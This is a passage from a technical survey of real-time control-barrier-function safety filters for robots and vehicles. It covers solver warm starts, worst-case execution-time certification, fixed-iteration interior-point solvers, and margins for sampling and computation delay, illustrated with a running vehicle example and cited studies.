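| 4 | 119 mm | 0.32 m/s | −24 mm | 0.03 m/s |
| 5 | 104 mm | 0.26 m/s | −26 mm | −0.01 m/s |

In the first case, h always stays positive. With a single cold-started update per period, the vehicle would have stopped half a metre inside the wall, so the warm start makes a large difference without extra computation. However, the command exceeds the limit of 2h in every period, with the excess settling at about 15%, so the CBF theorem doesn't cover this controller. Its safety follows instead from the coupled analysis of the vehicle and the solver.

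In the second case the exact filter would command 0.04 m/s. The truncated solver commands 0.52 m/s, and the vehicle hits the wall before the first period ends.

In this example, the vehicle stays out of the wall if and only if its last commanded speed, in m/s, is at most 15.4 times h, in metres. At 1 m/s, it has to detect the wall from at least 6.5 cm away. This condition is how the requirement that the first estimate be accurate enough applies here. Each newly detected obstacle changes the problem, so the old estimate has to meet that requirement again.

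A warm start therefore helps least when the active set changes suddenly, which is often when the safety filter is needed. Solve times show the same pattern. Dinh ran the active-set solver qpOASES, with its MPC settings, on a 30-step plan. Keeping the solver object and its last solution cut the median solve time by 39%, from 9.17 to 5.60 ms, but cut the 99th percentile by only 5%, from 9.43 to 8.96 ms. An engineer who sets a time limit based on the median would overestimate the saving in the slowest solves.

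One simple way to handle a new constraint is to run more updates in the period when it appears. For the vehicle at 2 cm, three updates in that period and one in each later period are enough to keep h positive. Another is to start the new constraint's multiplier high instead of at zero. With λ = 1, which corresponds to standing still, the first command is 0.02 m/s. But the vehicle then brakes more than necessary when the wall is still far away. With several obstacles, a multiplier that is too high can also push the action towards another obstacle, so the controller still has to check all the constraints.

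### Learned starting points

A neural network can predict a starting point from the current problem data without using the previous solution. This could help when an obstacle appears suddenly, because the network can predict a high multiplier as soon as the distance to it is known.

Sambharya, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-End Learning to Warm-Start for Real-Time Quadratic Optimization*, trained a network to predict a starting point for a first-order solver. The solver runs a fixed number of steps from that point, and the loss is the remaining residual, which here is the length of the change that one more step would make. The gradient comes from unrolling the solver steps, so training doesn't need exact solutions.

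Training through the steps matters because the nearest starting point isn't always the best. *Learning to Warm-Start Fixed-Point Optimization Algorithms* (Sambharya, Hall and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two variables that must not be negative and a solution at zero. Three starting points are the same distance from the solution, but one converges much sooner because the solver's clipping step sets its negative values to zero. A network trained only to minimize distance to the solution would get the same loss for all three.

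For the 2022 experiments, Sambharya and colleagues report that the learned start reduced the number of iterations by at least 30%, and by as much as 90% in some cases. The best results on the two control problems were:

| Problem | Residual required | Iterations without warm start | With learned start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle control | 0.01 | 639 | 48 |
| Vehicle control | 0.0001 | 2,126 | 882 |
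| Connected masses | 0.01 | 381 | 127 |
| Connected masses | 0.0001 | 1,019 | 663 |

The percentage saved again shrinks as the tolerance tightens. It also depends on training. When the network was trained with 5 solver steps instead of 50, the saving in the last row was 9%.

The comparison omits the most obvious alternative, starting from the previous period's solution, because the test problems were independent random samples with no previous period. The learned starting point easily beat the solution of the most similar training problem, but in a real control loop the previous solution is probably a much better start than that. The computations also ran on a cluster, so they don't show whether the network would save time on an onboard processor. Dinh's robot benchmark and the RISC-V controller both use ordinary warm starts.

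The 2023 work extended the method to other solvers, including OSQP, and allowed any number of solver steps after training. Because the network changes only the starting point, the solver converges even if the prediction is bad. But with a fixed number of steps, a bad prediction can still produce an unsafe action.

### What a statistical bound covers

Sambharya and colleagues also proved bounds for new problems drawn from the same distribution as the training problems. The 2022 bound applies to the average residual, which can be small even if a few residuals are large. Sambharya and Stellato (2024), in *Data-Driven Performance Guarantees for Classical and Learned Optimizers*, instead bound the probability that the solver misses a chosen tolerance after k steps. For a solver without learned parts, they run it on N independent sample problems and count the misses. If there are none, the probability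 of a miss is, with confidence 1 − δ, at most

1 − (δ/2)^(1/N).

For 10,000 samples and 99% confidence, the bound is 0.053%, or one problem in about 1,900. More samples lower the bound but never bring it to zero. When a network predicts the starting point, the bound must also account for the network's training, and it applies to a network with randomly drawn weights.

The method works for any quantity that can be computed, so an engineer can bound the violation of the safety constraint in physical units instead of bounding the solver's residual. But the bound isn't guaranteed to hold in every state. Suppose that in one problem out of 10,000, the vehicle doesn't detect a wall until it is within 6.5 cm. The solver could fail every time this happens and still satisfy the 0.053% bound.

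The sampling assumption is also hard to meet in a control loop. Each action influences the next state, so an inaccurate solver can steer the machine into states that were rare in the samples. Starting from the previous solution also makes successive errors depend on each other. Sambharya and Stellato's bound does allow a warm start from a fixed collection of solved problems, because errors on independent problems then remain independent.

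Sambharya and Stellato use worst-case convergence theory to reach a probability of exactly zero. This requires a limit on the distance between the starting point and the solution. For the vehicle, the controller can enforce this limit by clipping the predicted multiplier to between 0 and 1. After k updates, the excess speed is then at most 0.5^k(1 − αh), whatever the network predicts. A cold start has the same bound, so a good prediction improves the typical command but doesn't allow a smaller safety margin.

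## Showing that the solver will finish in time

A warm start shortens most solves, but even the slowest solve must meet the deadline. Benchmarks usually report the average solve time, and sometimes the largest time observed in the test. Neither is the worst-case execution time, which is an upper bound on solve time over all admissible inputs on given hardware and needs a proof.

The vehicle shows how these can differ. When the network proposes 1 m/s, an active-set solver solves one linear system if the wall is more than half a metre away and two if it is closer. If the vehicle spends 99% of its time in open space, the average is 1.01 systems. The worst case is two, but the largest value observed will be one in a test that never takes the vehicle within half a metre of a wall.

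### Why solve times vary

*Exact Worst-Case Execution-Time Analysis for Implicit Model Predictive Control* (Arnström, Broman and Axehill, 2023) treats the execution time as a function of the problem data and the state of the processor when the solve begins. The problem data determine how many iterations the solver needs and how large its linear systems are. The processor state includes the contents of the cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used instructions and data. If another task has just overwritten the cache, the same problem takes longer to solve because the processor has to fetch the solver's instructions and data from slower memory.

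Other tasks can also interrupt the solve. Suppose a solve takes up to 1.63 ms on its own, and an interrupt handler runs for 20 µs every millisecond. The handler can run twice during the solve, so the answer may take 1.67 ms, plus the time to reload whatever the handler pushed out of the cache.

A static analyser computes an upper bound on a program's running time from the program's code and a model of the hardware, without running the program. The bound is safe if the model is accurate, but for complicated programs it is often far too high. Measurements on the real processor are exact, but only for the problems and processor states that the engineer tried.

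### Finding every path through an active-set solver

Active-set solvers rarely come close to their exponential worst case in practice, but a guarantee has to rule it out. *A State-Dependent Updating Period For Certified Real-Time Model Predictive Control* (Alamir, 2015) says that the convergence analysis normally used to derive iteration bounds seems hard to apply to these methods. *A Unifying Complexity Certification Framework for Active-Set Methods for Convex Quadratic Programming* (Arnström and Axehill, 2020) avoids that analysis by computing every sequence of working sets that the solver can go through for one given controller. It builds on earlier methods for particular solvers.

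The QP must have fixed matrices, while its linear cost terms and its limits may depend linearly on parameters such as the state and the setpoint. For a given working set, the solution and its multipliers are then linear functions of the parameters, plus a constant. Each decision of the solver, such as which constraint to add, compares functions of this kind and so divides the parameter space along a boundary. The method starts with the whole space, applies the solver's first decision, and continues separately in each piece until the solver has finished in all of them. (Primal active-set solvers also produce some quadratic boundaries, because not all their iterates are linear in the parameters.)

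Suppose the vehicle has a top speed of 2 m/s and the network can propose any speed u_nom from 0 to 3 m/s. A dual active-set solver starts with an empty working set, which gives v = u_nom. If this speed is within both the barrier limit 2h and the top speed, the solver stops after solving one linear system. Otherwise it adds the limit that v exceeds by more, which is the barrier limit if h is below 1 m and the top speed if h is above 1 m. Solving a second linear system then gives the solution. The parameter space (h, u_nom) has three regions, and no admissible problem needs more than two linear systems.

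To get from iterations to time, Arnström and colleagues run one problem from each region on the actual processor. They prove that this gives the exact worst case under three conditions:

- The working set alone determines which instructions an iteration executes and which memory addresses it reads. A simple search for the smallest number in a list can violate this, because it stores a new minimum more often for some orderings than for others. They rewrote the search to remove the difference.
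- Every solve starts from the same processor state. They clear the processor's instruction cache before each solve. If the state varies in use, the tests can start from one that is at least as slow as any that will occur, but the result is then an upper bound instead of the exact worst case.
- Nothing interrupts the solver.

Arnström and colleagues applied the method to the predictive controller of an inverted pendulum on a cart, using a small 84 MHz microcontroller (the paper misprints the unit as GHz). With a ten-step plan, the QP has 10 variables and 20 constraints. The solver's worst case was 136,809 clock cycles, or 1.63 ms. A commercial static analyser gave a bound of 5.7 million cycles, or 68 ms. That bound is too loose to show that the solver would finish within even the vehicle's 50 ms control period, although the true worst case takes up about 3% of it. As a check, they ran a million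 random problems, and each took the number of cycles measured for its region.

The work before deployment grows quickly with the length of the plan:

| Steps in the plan | Problems to run | Analysis and test time | Worst-case solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 900 | 6 s | 0.58 ms |
| 8 | 8,236 | 1 min | 1.02 ms |
| 10 | 52,637 | 6 min | 1.63 ms |
| 12 | 261,341 | 34 min | 2.72 ms |
| 14 | 1,020,459 | 2.7 h | 3.84 ms |

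These numbers leave out every region whose sequence is the beginning of a longer one, since the longer sequence takes at least as much time. The solve times are for code compiled without optimization. Optimized code is faster but needs new measurements, as does a different compiler or chip. The partition stays valid as long as the controller and the algorithm don't change.

For safety filters, the main restriction is that the constraint matrix must be fixed. The vehicle meets this condition because the coefficient of v in its barrier row is always 1. A robot that moves around an obstacle usually doesn't, because its barrier rows change with its position. A warm start also makes the analysis larger. The pendulum solver always began with an empty working set, but a solver that keeps its last working set must be analyzed for every set it may start from. Rounding errors can add more sequences,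 as the certification of single-precision solvers showed.

### EIQP and its fixed iteration count

Wu, Xiao and Braatz (2025), in *EIQP*, describe an interior-point solver whose iteration count depends only on the size of the problem and the chosen tolerance. It always runs

N = ⌈ log((n + 1)/ε) / (−log(1 − 0.414213/√(n + 1))) ⌉

iterations, where n is the number of inequality constraints, ε is the tolerance and the brackets mean rounding up.

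The formula follows from the solver's starting point and step size. The solver first scales the problem data and sets all its variables to 1. This makes the sum of the products of variables and their multipliers, which should be zero at the solution, equal to n + 1, and keeps the residual at or below n + 1. Each iteration then multiplies both quantities by exactly 1 − 0.414213/√(n + 1), and N is the number of iterations needed to bring n + 1 down to ε. The constant is just under √2 − 1, the limit below which Wu and colleagues can prove that a full step keeps all the variables positive. The solver therefore never has to search for a step length, which could take a different amount of time in each solve.

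If the vehicle's speed must lie between 0 and 0.4 m/s, n is 2. With ε = 10⁻⁶, each iteration removes 24% of the error and the formula gives 55 iterations. An active-set solver needs to solve two linear systems for the same problem. For larger problems, the formula gives hundreds of iterations, whereas Wu and colleagues expect ordinary interior-point solvers to finish in fewer than 50. But those solvers use rules of thumb that have no convergence proof, and they can diverge.

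The iteration count is higher, but it applies to a barrier filter whose rows change in every period. Gradient methods don't have this advantage. In Alamir's bound for a fast gradient method, the guaranteed progress depends on the ratio of the smallest to the largest curvature of the cost. If the ratio is 1 to 10,000, the bound falls by only about 1% per iteration. Alamir adds the constraints to the cost as penalties, and a stricter constraint tolerance requires a heavier penalty, which makes the ratio smaller and slows the guaranteed progress.

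EIQP also detects infeasible problems within the same N iterations, which sets a known limit on how long the controller may have to wait before it switches to another source of action. The solver works on an extended problem with two extra non-negative numbers, τ and κ. In the limit, τ stays positive if the original QP has a solution, and κ stays positive if it has none. After N iterations, EIQP reports infeasibility if τ is smaller than κ. Otherwise it divides its result by τ and returns the action.

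Wu and colleagues tested this on sets of 100 random infeasible problems, each set with a different condition number for the cost matrix. EIQP recognized every problem as infeasible, but OSQP missed some even with a limit of 500,000 iterations. The constraints in these problems contradicted each other by a full unit, but a safety filter can face much smaller contradictions. If the vehicle can't drive slower than 0.3 m/s, the filter's problem becomes infeasible at h = 0.15 m, and just past that point the contradiction is tiny. The tests don't show how reliably a solver with a finite tolerance handles such a problem.

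### From iterations to milliseconds

A proof of the iteration count does not show how long each iteration takes. Because EIQP does a fixed amount of arithmetic for problems of a given size, Wu and colleagues propose timing it once on the chosen processor and using the result for all problems of that size. On a desktop computer, a cruise-control filter took 0.065 ms on average with EIQP (standard deviation 0.008 ms) and 0.297 ms with MATLAB's active-set solver (standard deviation 0.252 ms).

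Fixing the iteration count made the timing more regular, but Wu and colleagues also describe the execution time as certified to be below 0.075 ms. That limit is only 1.25 standard deviations above the average, so if the times were normally distributed, about one solve in ten would exceed it. Since the iteration count is fixed, the remaining variation must come from the computer and from small differences in how the program handles different data. For example, the linear solver swaps matrix rows depending on their values, which changes the order of memory accesses. Proving a limit on the execution time would require controlling these effects, as Arnström and colleagues did on their microcontroller.

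Wu and colleagues also used EIQP for a simulated fighter aircraft with a control period of 50 ms and ε = 10⁻⁸. The iteration counts below follow from the formula, with eight limits for each step of the plan:

| Steps in the plan | Iterations | Solve time | Average constraint violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 331 | 1.6 ms | 0 |
| 10 | 485 | 8.7 ms | 0 |
| 15 | 605 | 22.8 ms | 0.0001 |
| 20 | 709 | 47.6 ms | 0.0009 |
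| 25 | 801 | 86.3 ms | 0.0103 |

The number of iterations grows slowly with the length of the plan, but each iteration solves a larger linear system, so a plan five times as long takes 54 times as long to compute. Computing the 20-step plan leaves less than 5% of the period to spare. In the cruise-control test, the standard deviation of the solve time was 12% of the average, and similar variation here would cause frequent overruns.

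The longer plans violate constraints even though the solver runs all its iterations. Wu and colleagues attribute this to poorer conditioning and say that a smaller ε would remove the violations but take more time. The tolerance applies to the scaled problem, so an engineer has to convert it into physical units using a scaling factor that depends on the problem data. Wu and colleagues recommend the ten-step plan for their computer.

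Extending the control period to fit a longer solve isn't always an option. Alamir shows that the updating period has an upper limit as well as a lower one. Above the upper limit, the stability guarantee fails even though the solver has time for more iterations, because the system goes too long without a correction.

### Explicit formulas and the region test

A filter with few constraints may not need an iterative solver at all. The explicit filter of Mestres and colleagues has a separate formula for each active set. Let G_a and d_a contain the rows and limits of the constraints in a candidate active set. If the filter minimizes ½‖u − u_nom‖², the formulas for the multipliers and the action are

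λ = (G_a G_aᵀ)⁻¹(G_a u_nom − d_a), u = u_nom − G_aᵀλ.

The candidate is correct if it passes a region test, which requires that the rows of G_a are linearly independent, no multiplier is negative, and the action strictly satisfies every other constraint. For the vehicle with a proposed speed of 1 m/s, the set containing the barrier limit gives λ = 1 − 2h, so it passes when h is at most 0.5 m, and the empty set passes when h is larger.

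In each control period, the controller first tests the active set from the previous period. If the set passes, its formula gives the same action as the exact QP. If it fails, the controller finds the new set by checking all candidates, calling a QP solver or using a trained classifier. In an aircraft simulation, the controller had to do this in only 8 of 3,000 periods. In a simulation of three quadrotors among 16 obstacles, the controller called a solver in 112 of 2,000 periods, and the filter was 6.74 times faster on average than one that called the solver in every period.

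The worst case doesn't improve, however. When the active set changes, the quadrotor controller runs the test, which fails, and then the complete solver, so that control period takes slightly longer than it would without the explicit formula. Like warm starts, the formula often saves no time when a fast answer matters most.

Checking every candidate set of active constraints removes the need for a solver and puts a fixed upper limit on computation. The constraints in a set must have linearly independent rows, so a set can't have more constraints than there are inputs. With two inputs and eight constraints, there are 37 possible sets, which even a small processor can check quickly. The quadrotor example, with nine inputs and 72 constraints, has tens of billions. In tests on random problems, Mestres and colleagues found that checking all the sets was faster than OSQP when there were many inputs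 and few constraints.

### A motor drive with a 150 µs sampling window

If the constraint matrices are fixed and the problem is small, a program can calculate all the formulas and regions before deployment. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, did this at Bosch for an electric motor that needs new input voltages every 150 µs. The state is two currents, and the action is two voltages.

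The motor filter uses a set of currents chosen so that some admissible voltage can always keep the motor inside it. The barrier function is h = 1 − γ, where γ is the factor by which the set would have to be scaled for the present state to lie exactly on its edge. h is 1 at the origin, which lies inside the set, and 0 on the edge. The filter lets h fall by at most a fraction s of its value in each period. At s = 1, the motor filter changes the voltages only when the next state would otherwise leave the set, and smaller values make it correct them earlier and more gently. For the vehicle, s is 0.1.

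This QP's solution depends on five numbers: the two currents, the two proposed voltages and h. Wabersich and colleagues solved it in advance for all values of these numbers and obtained 127 regions, each with a linear formula for the voltages. During operation, the processor only has to find the right region and evaluate its formula. This took between 14.5 and 23.7 µs on average, depending on s. They report a worst case of 28.04 µs over all 127 regions, which leaves 121.96 µs of the window for reading the sensors and generating the voltages.

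This worst case is less than twice the average, compared with the thirtyfold difference in the two-obstacle example. Wabersich and colleagues call their worst case theoretical but don't explain how it accounts for caches or interrupts. More than 80% of the window is free, so moderate delays from these sources wouldn't cause an overrun.

The approach depends on the problem being small. For a simulated chain of five pendulums with ten state variables, Wabersich and colleagues used a general solver during operation. That QP had 55 variables and took an average of 3.4 ms to solve, with a standard deviation of 1.7 ms. They give no worst-case time.

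When an online solver would be too slow, they suggest training a neural network to approximate γ. A network performs the same arithmetic for every input, so its execution time is easier to bound. But they state that the formal safety guarantees "remain tied to the exact formulation". If the network's error is at most ε, the state is only guaranteed to approach a neighbourhood of the safe set, and the size of that neighbourhood depends on ε. In a simulated steering task, the exact filter took 5.95 ms per step and the learned version took 5.47 ms. Using the learned version there would mean giving up the strict guarantee for an 8% reduction in computation time, although its timing should also be more predictable.

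### What a million solves without an overrun show

Without a proof, tests can still limit the probability of an overrun, meaning a solve that takes longer than the control period. Suppose each solve overruns with probability p, independently of the others. The probability of N solves without an overrun is (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N.

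After one million solves without an overrun, the 95% confidence bound on the probability of an overrun is about 3 in a million per solve. At 1 kHz, this test takes less than 17 minutes. A controller at that rate solves 3.6 million problems an hour, so the bound still allows about 11 overruns an hour. In general, a test without overruns shows with 95% confidence that the average time between overruns is at least a third of the test's length. To support a claim of at most one overrun in 1,000 hours, the controller therefore has to run for 3,000 hours, or about four months, without an overrun.

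The calculation also requires solves to be independent, which they rarely are in a control loop. Each solve depends on the previous one because successive problems are similar, the solver is warm-started, and the cache holds data from earlier work. Other tasks on the processor often run at regular intervals and may coincide with the solver many times in a row.

The aircraft simulation by Mestres and colleagues gives an idea of the size of this effect. The active set changed 8 times in 3,000 periods, so it stayed the same for about 375 periods at a time. A million solves would contain only about 2,700 such stretches. Suppose that the stretches are independent, but that the solves within a stretch are either all on time or all late. A million solves without an overrun would then still be compatible with about 11 late stretches an hour at 1 kHz. Each would produce around 375 late answers in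 a row, leaving the machine without a new action for more than a third of a second, which it may not tolerate even if it tolerates single overruns.

The tests must also represent actual use. A million solves on an empty test track are weak evidence of how long the solver will take on a street where obstacles appear suddenly. The bound no longer applies if the finished product runs another task on the same processor or the solver receives a different warm start.

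Random sampling makes the solves independent, but it can easily miss the slowest problems. If the longest sequence of working sets occurs in one ten-millionth of the parameter space, a million random samples have a 90% chance of missing it. The pendulum controller has eight parameters, and a grid with as many points as its 89,149 regions would have only about four values for each parameter. The partition method finds the region with the longest sequence, however small that region is.

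An engineer who can't control the processor state can therefore combine the two approaches. They can use the partition or a fixed iteration count to identify the most demanding computation, then time it repeatedly with an empty cache and all the other tasks running. A later run could still take longer than the slowest one measured, so the controller also needs a planned response to an overrun.

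## Allowing for the delay between measurement and action

Even an exact action delivered before its deadline can be unsafe, because the filter computed it for the last measured state and the machine has since moved. The action takes effect only after the computation finishes, and the controller then holds it constant until the next update. Faster updates shorten the holding time but not the computing time, so the two effects need separate treatment.

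### Holding an action between updates

If the controller holds the speed αh for a period T, the vehicle's distance falls from h to (1 − αT)h. The distance stays non-negative if αT ≤ 1, the half-second limit mentioned at the start.

Most machines have no such simple formula for the next state, so their designers add a margin that keeps the CBF inequality true until the next update. *Robust Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2023) calculates the margin from how quickly the terms of the inequality change with the state and how far the state can be from the one the filter used. For the vehicle, only the term αh changes. At up to 1 m/s, it moves at most 5 cm in 50 ms, so the margin is 2 × 0.05 = 0.1 m/s, and the vehicle stops 5 cm short of the wall.

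A margin based on the actual speed wastes less space. The vehicle will be at h − vT when the period ends, so it is enough to require v ≤ α(h − vT), or v ≤ αh/(1 + αT). At 0.2 m this allows 0.364 m/s, compared with 0.3 m/s for the fixed margin, and it leaves no unused space at the wall. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, compared such conditions by how much they restrict the action. In their simulations, a steered robot and a turning spacecraft completed tasks under the paper's less restrictive conditions that they could not complete under earlier ones. Yang, Belta and Tron (2019), in *Self triggered Control for Safety Critical Systems Using Control Barrier Functions*, started from a given action and calculated a "safe period" for which the controller may hold it.

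Many engineers sample fast and expect any safety violation to be small. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (Bahati, Ong and Ames, 2024) makes that expectation precise and gives a stricter condition that preserves the original safe set. The sampling rate needed depends on the machine. In a Segway simulation from *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (Singletary, Chen and Ames, 2020), the robot had to stay within half a metre of a point. An ordinary filter kept it there at 40 updates per second but failed at 20, and it also failed with a delay of 30 ms.

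A period of 1 ms was too long in one simulation by Brunke, Zhou and colleagues (2024), reported in *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*. They used a quadrotor model with an elliptical safe set. At some states in that set, the action has no immediate effect on h, so the coefficients in the CBF row are zero and the filter accepts any action. A millisecond later, that action has moved the system to a state where the filter must sharply correct the next one. The proposed action was a constant −0.1, but the filter's output jumped between −3.20 and 2.04 and the system left the safe set. Under the usual definition, such an h isn't a valid CBF. One of their several fixes was a term in the filter's objective that pulls the action towards a known safe controller near these states.

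### A delay of one period

Now suppose that the controller needs a whole period to compute each speed. It measures the distance at the start of a period, and the vehicle drives at the resulting speed during the next one. With T = 0.25 s and the vehicle standing 0.4 m from the wall, this happens:

| Period | Distance at the start | Speed computed | Speed driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 m | 0.8 m/s | 0 |
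| 2 | 0.4 m | 0.8 m/s | 0.8 m/s |
| 3 | 0.2 m | 0.4 m/s | 0.8 m/s |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 m/s |
| 5 | −0.1 m | −0.2 m/s | 0 |

Each speed is the exact solution for the distance at which the controller computed it, and each arrives on time, but the vehicle still ends up 10 cm inside the wall. Without the delay, the distances would have been 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025 m.

The delayed distances follow h_{k+1} = h_k − αT h_{k−1}. If ρ is the ratio of one distance to the previous one, the next ratio is 1 − αT/ρ. The vehicle starts from standstill and doesn't move in the first period, so ρ starts at 1. If αT ≤ 1/4, ρ falls towards (1 + √(1 − 4αT))/2 but never below it, so h stays positive. If αT is larger, the ratio has no fixed point, and ρ keeps falling until h is zero or negative. The delay therefore cuts the longest usable period from 0.5 s to 0.125 s.

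The vehicle's normal 50 ms period gives αT = 0.1, which meets the condition. But the condition assumes the vehicle starts from a standstill. If the vehicle is moving at 1 m/s when it detects the wall, it will cover another 5 cm before any correction takes effect, and it has to detect the wall from at least 5.64 cm away.

Sensors, networks and actuators also add delay. For a total delay of n periods, the limit from standstill is αT ≤ nⁿ/(n + 1)ⁿ⁺¹. With a 50 ms period, the vehicle can tolerate three periods of delay but not four. As updates become faster while the total delay τ stays the same, the limit approaches ατ ≤ 1/e, or about 0.18 s for the vehicle, so faster sampling can't compensate for a delay longer than that.

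### The compute-constrained filter

Ogri, Owolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Compute-Constrained Safety Filters with Neuromorphic Event Triggering*, derived a margin that covers both the holding time and the computing time. Their method applies to linear systems ẋ = Ax + Bu + d, where the disturbance d is unknown but never larger than d̄. They define the residual

r(x, u) = −∇h(x)ᵀ(Ax + Bu) − α(h(x)) + d̄‖∇h(x)‖.

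The CBF inequality holds under every allowed disturbance if r ≤ 0. With no disturbance, r for the vehicle is v − αh, the amount by which its speed v exceeds the limit αh.

Let T be an upper bound on the solve time, which the methods of the previous section can supply. The controller applies each new action exactly T seconds after it starts the computation and stores any result that is ready earlier. The derivation then has four steps:

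1. While the solver works, the old action remains in force. If its residual grows at a rate of at most a, it stays safe for T seconds provided that r ≤ −aT at the start.
2. The solver returns an action with r ≤ −δ at the measured state. Before the controller applies this action, the state changes, and the new action's residual grows at a rate of at most b. When the action takes effect, r ≤ −δ + bT.
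3. This action must in turn remain safe during the next computation. At the moment it takes effect, its residual should therefore be at most −aT − κ, where κ is a small reserve that gives the controller time to notice that it needs a new solve. This requires (a + b)T + κ ≤ δ.
4. The tightened problem must have a solution at every safe state. The margin δ therefore has to be below δ_feas, the largest margin that some admissible action can meet at every safe state.

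Ogri and colleagues state the condition with strict inequalities, (a + b)T + κ < δ < δ_feas. The strict form leaves some time between applying one action and starting the next computation.

If the vehicle can drive at up to 1 m/s in either direction, its residual grows by at most 2 m/s per second, so a = b = 2. With T = 50 ms and κ = 0.01 m/s, δ must exceed 0.21 m/s, and the vehicle stops about 10.5 cm from the wall. At the wall, the best action is to reverse at 1 m/s, so δ_feas is 1 m/s. With T = 0.25 s, (a + b)T alone is 1 m/s, so no valid margin exists. If the vehicle can't reverse, δ_feas is zero and the method doesn't apply.

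With the 10.5 cm margin, the CBF inequality holds at every instant, and the designer needs only bounds on r instead of a formula for the whole motion. A vehicle that starts from standstill does not need the margin to stay out of the wall at 50 ms, because the plain filter already prevents the collision. Unlike tightening against truncation, the margin accounts for the machine's movement, on the assumption that the returned action already satisfies the tightened constraint.

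The controller can solve at irregular intervals. Ogri and colleagues use two leaky accumulators, modelled on neurons, and start a solve when either reaches its threshold. The safety accumulator fills while r is above −aT − κ, at a rate of k times the excess. Without leakage, and with r growing at its fastest rate, it reaches kκ²/(2a) by the time r reaches −aT, so a threshold no higher than this starts the solve in time. If r grows more slowly, the accumulator has longer to fill and starts the solve at a lower r. The other accumulator fills when the held action differs too much from the one the nominal controller would now choose.

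They tested the filter on a simulated spacecraft approaching a target for 120 seconds, with T = 0.05 s:

| Filter | Largest residual | Solves |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic, no margin | about 0.004 | 2,401 |
| Periodic, with margin | −0.012 | 2,401 |
| Event-triggered, with margin | −0.006 | 142 |

The filter without a margin broke the CBF condition, although h stayed positive throughout. A test that recorded only h would have missed this violation, even though the safety proof no longer applied to the run. The event-triggered filter needed 94% fewer solves than the periodic filters. Only 4 of its 142 solves were for safety. The other 138 kept the action close to the nominal controller's, so the reduction depends strongly on how much deviation the designer accepts.

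The simulation covered only one trajectory and one disturbance. The design also had little slack, with a margin δ of 0.0153 and a δ_feas of about 0.0163. With the same κ, a time bound above 57 ms would have left no valid margin. The proof also assumes exact knowledge of the state, a correct time bound and a solver that always returns a feasible point, though not necessarily an optimal one. A solver with feasible iterates could therefore stop early, but an ordinary truncated dual solver doesn't meet this requirement.

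### More accuracy or more updates

Stopping the solver earlier allows more frequent updates, so truncation error and delay pull in opposite directions. The vehicle's dual solver shows this if each update of the multiplier takes 25 ms, which is unrealistically slow but keeps the numbers simple. The vehicle starts from standstill at 0.4 m, the solver starts from λ = 0 every time, and each speed takes effect one period late:

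| Updates per solve | Control period | Furthest point inside the wall |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75 ms | 7.1 cm |
| 5 | 125 ms | 1.6 cm |
| 6 | 150 ms | 1.2 cm |
| 7 | 175 ms | 2.6 cm |
| 10 | 250 ms | 10.0 cm |

Truncation causes nearly all the penetration when the solver runs only a few updates, while delay causes nearly all of it at ten updates, where the solver is almost exact. All of these settings need a margin to be safe, but six updates would need the smallest one from this starting point.

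*Experimental Investigation of Control Updating Period Monitoring In Industrial PLC-based Fast MPC* (2014) describes the same trade-off between solvers. A solver that makes more progress per iteration can fail where a less efficient one with shorter iterations succeeds, because the problem changes too much during each long iteration. *Monitoring Control Updating Period In Fast Gradient Based NMPC* (2012) varies the number of iterations during operation. The machine follows the previously planned sequence of actions until the new one is ready, instead of holding a single action for the whole computation.

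Rough, frequent updates have theoretical support. In *Suboptimal and Reduced-Order MPC via Timescale Separation*, Di Gregorio, Carnevale and Notarstefano (2026) treat the sampling time as a design parameter and run a finite number of solver iterations in each period. They prove that with sufficiently fast sampling, the MPC problem stays feasible and the system settles at its target, even if the model leaves out fast dynamics such as the current in a motor. But the processor must still complete those iterations within the short period, which the theorem doesn't guarantee.

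### Changing the update rate during operation

A machine far from any obstacle can wait longer for its next action. Domenighini, Pazzaglia and colleagues, in *Resource-Aware Rate-Adaptive Control with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions and Real-Time Guarantees*, let the optimization choose the period along with the action. In discrete time, their CBF condition is

h(x_{k+1}) ≥ h(x_k)·e^(−αT_k),

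where T_k is the period for which the controller will hold the action. At 0.2 m, the vehicle may drive at 0.38 m/s if it holds the speed for 50 ms, but only at 0.28 m/s if it holds it for 400 ms. The cost function penalizes short periods, so the controller updates often only when that improves the motion enough. It computes each action and period while the previous action is in force.

In the simulation, three mobile robots drove past obstacles and shared one processor, on which each computation took 50 ms. Before each computation, a scheduling algorithm calculated the shortest next period that would still let the other robots' controllers meet their deadlines. This period was 150 ms in the worst case, and the longest allowed was 400 ms.

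| | Adaptive period | Fixed 250 ms | Fixed 150 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average processor use | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| Elapsed time | 6.1 s | 6.6 s | 7.4 s |
| Control energy | 2.11 | 2.24 | 1.73 |

A fixed period of 400 ms made the problem infeasible near the obstacles, and the processor couldn't keep up with a fixed period of 50 ms. The fixed 150 ms controller took the longest even though it made the most updates. Its control energy, which in this test depends only on forward speed, shows that it drove more slowly. The table is therefore better evidence of saved computation than of greater safety.

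The approach works best when the robots reach their obstacles at different times. If several need fast updates at once, the problem can become infeasible. Domenighini and colleagues suggest adding a slack variable to the CBF condition, but this gives up the safety guarantee. The condition also covers only the update instants, and the motion between them is safe only up to an error that shrinks with the period. Because the period and the action are chosen together, the problem is no longer a QP. The simulation used a general nonlinear solver and assumed a 50 ms bound on its solve time, which would be hard to prove.

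A robot may need more computing time before it gets close to an obstacle, so reacting to the present danger can also be too late. In *Predictive Allocation of Computational Resources for Model Predictive Controllers*, Domenighini, Kaheni and colleagues therefore allocate processor time in advance.

### Predicting the state when the action takes effect

A margin covers every movement the machine might make during the delay. But the controller usually knows the actions it has already sent, so it can calculate where they will take the machine. Singletary and colleagues store the actions that have not yet taken effect, integrate the model forward through them, and apply the CBF condition at the predicted state. The constraint remains linear in the action, so the problem is still a QP, and the only extra computation is the integration.

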